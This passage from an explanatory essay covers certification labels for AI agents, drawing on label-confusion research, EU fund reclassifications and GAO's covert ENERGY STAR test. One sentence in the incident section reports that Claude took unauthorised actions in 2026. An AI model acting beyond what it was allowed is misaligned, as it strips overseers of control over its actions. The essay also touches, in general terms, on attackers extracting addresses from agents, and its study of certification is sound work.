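A label can also lose its meaning when other schemes introduce their own labels. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011), in *Label Confusion*, studied labels whose exact standards buyers don't know. They found that even a little uncertainty can destroy much of a label's value, and that adding more labels makes the problem worse.

As a simplified example, suppose that products' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each label's pass mark is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. Sellers know the pass marks and take any label they can get. Buyers can see only whether a product has a label.

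| Labels on the market | Products with at least one label | Average score with a label | Average score without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 33 |
| 2 | 67% | 63 | 25 |
| 5 | 83% | 57 | 14 |
| 10 | 91% | 54 | 8 |

With ten labels, almost every product has one, and the average labelled product is barely safer than the average product on the market, which scores 50. Buyers who cannot rank the labels have to discount them all equally. A maker whose product scores 95 gets no more credit for passing the strictest examination than for passing the easiest, so it has no reason to pay for the strictest one. A missing label becomes more informative as labels multiply, but it helps buyers avoid only a few products.

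Buyers also judge a label partly by which companies carry it. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he wouldn't join a club that would have him as a member. Suppose a buyer thinks a label is equally likely to be strict or lax. A company known for leaking data would have a 10% chance of earning a strict label and an 80% chance of earning a lax one. When the buyer sees the label on that company's product, their estimate of the chance that it is strict falls from 50% to 11%. The label therefore does little to help such a company prove that it has improved. It also becomes less useful to Tarn if Tarn carries it too.

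AI buyers are beginning to encounter several different labels. In 2026 Schellman began auditing agents under AIUC-1, BSI offered its Mark of Trust for AI risk management, and the TÜV organisations were preparing three certificates of their own. TrustArc also has a seal. A shop may soon have to compare four customer-service agents that each carry a different badge, and it will be able to tell very little from the badges about whether anyone tested the agent by attacking it or only reviewed how the company manages its risks.

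Having several labels is not a problem if buyers can tell them apart. The schemes might examine different risks, and competition might improve the tests. A scheme owner could check whether buyers see the difference by asking 200 of them which of two labels is harder to get. If about half answer correctly, they are probably guessing. Another warning sign is that companies move from a strict scheme to a cheaper one without losing sales. Scheme owners could help by publishing their tests and refusal rates in a common format, and large customers could help by stating which labels they accept.

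### The funds that left the strictest category

In 2022 and 2023, European asset managers moved hundreds of investment funds out of the strictest sustainability category in EU law. This shows what can happen when many products lose a label at once, although it is not an example of certification, because the managers classify their own funds.

The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation, which took effect in March 2021, has three categories of fund, named after its articles. According to Delano, a Luxembourg business publication, Article 9 or "dark green" funds have sustainable investment as their objective, Article 8 or "light green" funds promote environmental or social characteristics, and Article 6 funds do neither.

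In the last quarter of 2022, managers moved 307 funds from Article 9 to Article 8. Those funds held €175 billion, or 40% of the Article 9 category, according to the research firm Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q4 2022* (2023). Morningstar's *ESG fund downgrade accelerates* puts the total at €170.1 billion and reports that managers downgraded another €99 billion in January 2023. Only about 350 funds moved in the two quarters combined, so the January total may include funds already counted in the first.

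The main cause was a clarification by the European Securities and Markets Authority in mid-2022 that Article 9 funds were supposed to hold only sustainable investments, apart from items such as cash. It clarified an answer that the European Commission had given a year earlier, as Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q2 2023* explains. According to Delano, a second cause was that managers had to publish more detail about their funds from January 2023, and many reviewed their classifications beforehand.

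Funds that track an index had particular difficulty because their managers can't simply drop an unsuitable company that is in the index. They made up 41% of the downgrades, according to ETF Stream's *ETFs share of Article 9 shrinks by 80%*. Their share of the Article 9 category fell from 24.1% in September 2022 to 5.1% in mid-January 2023.

A fund could lose its category even if its holdings hadn't changed, because the rule had become clearer. These downgrades probably made the category more accurate, though they also made it look less reliable. But Investment Officer reported afterward that managers of the most sustainable funds still weren't sure they met the requirements.

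The effect on investors is hard to measure. Article 9 funds took in €5.1 billion in the last quarter of 2022, then a record low, and €1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2023. In 2023 as a whole they took in €4.3 billion, while investors withdrew €27 billion from Article 8 funds and put €93 billion into Article 6 funds, according to Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q4 2023*.

Loss of faith in the sustainability categories is only one possible explanation for this. When a popular fund left Article 9, any new money it attracted counted towards Article 8 instead, even if its investors hadn't noticed the change. Morningstar's *Article 8 funds suffered their highest quarterly outflows in Q4 2023* reports that actively managed Article 9 funds continued to attract money until the last quarter of 2023, which doesn't suggest a sudden collapse of trust. Morningstar's *SFDR Article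 8 and Article 9 Funds Q3 2023* attributes the falling inflows to both economic and regulatory factors. A better test would compare each downgraded fund with a similar one that kept its category.

AI schemes also contain vague terms, such as "AI agent", which AIUC-1 doesn't define. If AIUC later ruled that an agent includes every tool it can use, companies that had left their payment tools out of the assessment might lose their certificates in the same month. A scheme owner can reduce this risk by testing its definitions on borderline products before the scheme launches. If it still has to change its interpretation, it should list that in the public register as the reason for each certificate lost as a result, so that buyers don't assume the products got worse.

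### When a certified product causes harm

Whether an accident shows that a certificate was wrong depends on the claims it certified, though people naturally conclude that it was wrong. The one-page certificate imagined earlier for Tarn's agent covered its refund limits, refund decisions and protection of addresses, and would end if Tarn changed the underlying model.

| Incident | Does it refute the certificate? | What the certifier should do |
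|---|---|---|
| The payment program pays a £50 refund | Yes, if it is the version the certifier tested. One payment above £20 is enough. | Suspend the certificate and find the cause |
| Attackers obtain addresses in 20 of 10,000 attempts | No. The failure rate is 0.2%, and the certificate allowed for up to 0.5%. | Have Tarn fix the weakness, and write similar attacks for the retest |
| Attackers obtain addresses in 100 of 10,000 attempts | Almost certainly. An agent this weak would survive 600 such attacks only about once in 400 tries. | Suspend the certificate and check whether the test attacks were too easy |
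| Thieves take addresses from a shop's own computers | No. They were outside the scope. | Explain this publicly |
| The agent leaks addresses after Tarn replaces the model | No. The certificate had already ended. | Find out why the badge was still on display |

A certifier can use its scope statement as an excuse to ignore reports of harm. Suppose a scheme receives 50 reports of serious harm in a year and correctly rules that 45 are out of scope. Each ruling may be fair, but the scheme is evidently not testing for most of the serious harms reported to it, and it should widen its scope or change the wording on its badge.

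An incident rarely shows that a management system's certificate was wrong. Anthropic has been certified under ISO/IEC 42001 since January 2025, and the unauthorised actions that Claude took in 2026 do not prove the certifier wrong, because the standard sets no limit on how often a model may misbehave. An auditor should ask whether the certificate covered the activities involved, whether Anthropic had assessed the risk, and how it responded. The pauses in training and the independent review that Anthropic arranged with METR are evidence of a response. But a certificate that hardly any incident could refute gives buyers little information about incidents.

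### From a complaint to a corrected certificate

Whatever makes a label inaccurate, a scheme needs a way to discover the error and correct it. The first step is to accept complaints from anyone, including shoppers, employees and rival companies. The scheme should publish how many complaints it receives and how it responds, so that buyers would notice if it decided, as TRUSTe did, that none required a change. Someone other than the original certifier should decide serious complaints.

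Competitors can be especially useful because they have the equipment and the motive to look for faults. According to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Energy Star Program* (2010), competitors' complaints about LG's refrigerators led LG and the US Department of Energy to agree on test methods in 2008. The department later ordered LG to remove the government's ENERGY STAR label from some models by January 2010. But competitors also have a motive to exaggerate. The scheme should therefore ask a company that complains about Tarn for the prompts and logs needed to repeat the failure, but accept a screenshot from an ordinary shopper.

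The certifier should then retest the product without warning. It could open an account as an ordinary shop and use newly written attacks, if Tarn agreed to such tests when it applied. The scheme should also retest products nobody has complained about. If 10% of its 400 certified agents no longer met the criteria, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96% of the time. But each agent would have only a 7.5% chance of being selected, so the scheme should also retest agents that have recently changed.

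If the retest confirms a serious failure, the scheme should suspend the certificate immediately, without waiting to learn the cause. Unlike a sticker on a refrigerator, an AI label can be hosted on the scheme's own server, so the scheme can replace the badge image with a suspension notice on every shop's website within minutes. The notice should state which claim is in doubt, since a leaked address, for instance, is no reason to suspend the finding that the payment program blocks large refunds. Tarn should also be able to appeal, because it could lose customers over a mistaken suspension.

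If Tarn cannot repair the agent by a fixed deadline, the scheme should withdraw the certificate publicly and notify the shops that rely on it. The scheme should keep the entry in the register and give the reason for the withdrawal. If it deleted the entry, Tarn could apply to another certifier without revealing that it had lost a certificate.

The scheme may also have to correct certificates it has given to other companies. Suppose the certifier discovers that the program it used to mark the tests of 60 products missed half of all leaks. For each product with no recorded leaks in 600 attacks, the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.5% to 1%. The certifier should issue corrected certificates that show both figures and retest the products, starting with those that handle the most personal data.

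Past customers may need a remedy too. In January 2010 the manufacturer Haier settled a Department of Energy investigation into four freezer models that, because of a faulty part, might have used more energy than it had reported. Haier agreed to repair customers' freezers at home for free and to report on its progress within about six months, according to GAO. Tarn could fix its agent in every shop with one update, but the update could not undo the disclosure of an address that a stranger had already seen.

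### ENERGY STAR and the petrol-powered alarm clock

In June 2009 GAO began a covert test of ENERGY STAR, which by then covered more than 40,000 product models. Investigators invented four manufacturers that had little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and all four became official partners within two weeks. As partners, the fake companies could download the certification labels before the programme had approved any of their products.

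GAO investigators submitted 20 invented products with specifications that met the criteria. ENERGY STAR approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator. Officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the description because the energy figures were plausible. The picture of an approved air cleaner showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. When officials questioned a dehumidifier that seemed too efficient, they accepted the investigators' emailed confirmation of the figure.

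ENERGY STAR approved 14 of the 16 products that did not need outside verification and rejected none. Of the four that did need it, the programme rejected two, a ventilating fan and a light bulb. Officials checked with the testing body for the fan and found that it had never tested the product. But they approved the air cleaner, which also needed outside verification, after accepting the company's word that it met a safety standard. The requirement worked only when officials contacted the testing body themselves. An AI certifier should likewise get test results directly from the laboratory, not from the applicant.

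GAO tested only how products got certified, not products already on sale, so its results don't show how many real ENERGY STAR products failed to meet the standard. Officials said that manufacturers tested one another's products and that the programme ran its own tests after certification. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran ENERGY STAR with the Department of Energy, admitted that it tested only products that sold in large numbers. Officials also hoped that the threat of prosecution would deter false claims, but the forms cited the wrong title of the US Code.

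GAO also cites a 2008 *Consumer Reports* article that criticised the label's lax standards and test methods that had fallen behind the technology. A scheme can therefore become easier to pass even if its criteria stay the same. The same will happen to an AI scheme that keeps testing with old attacks after developers have learned to block them.

The agencies had begun planning changes before GAO published its report, and Graham reported in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* that they were making the programme less vulnerable to fraud. From 2011, manufacturers could use the label only after a recognised laboratory had tested their products and an outside body had certified them.

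There is much less evidence that the new system worked than that the old one failed. GAO's results suggest that the new system should have stopped most invented products, as long as somebody checked the laboratory results at the source. It is less clear from those results whether it stopped real products that narrowly missed the standard, because manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers. Testing products bought from shops would help to settle this, although a low failure rate could mean either accurate labels or lenient testers.

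The most direct check would be to repeat GAO's test. Each year, the owner of an AI certification scheme could submit an agent with known faults under an invented company's name and publish the certifier's decision.
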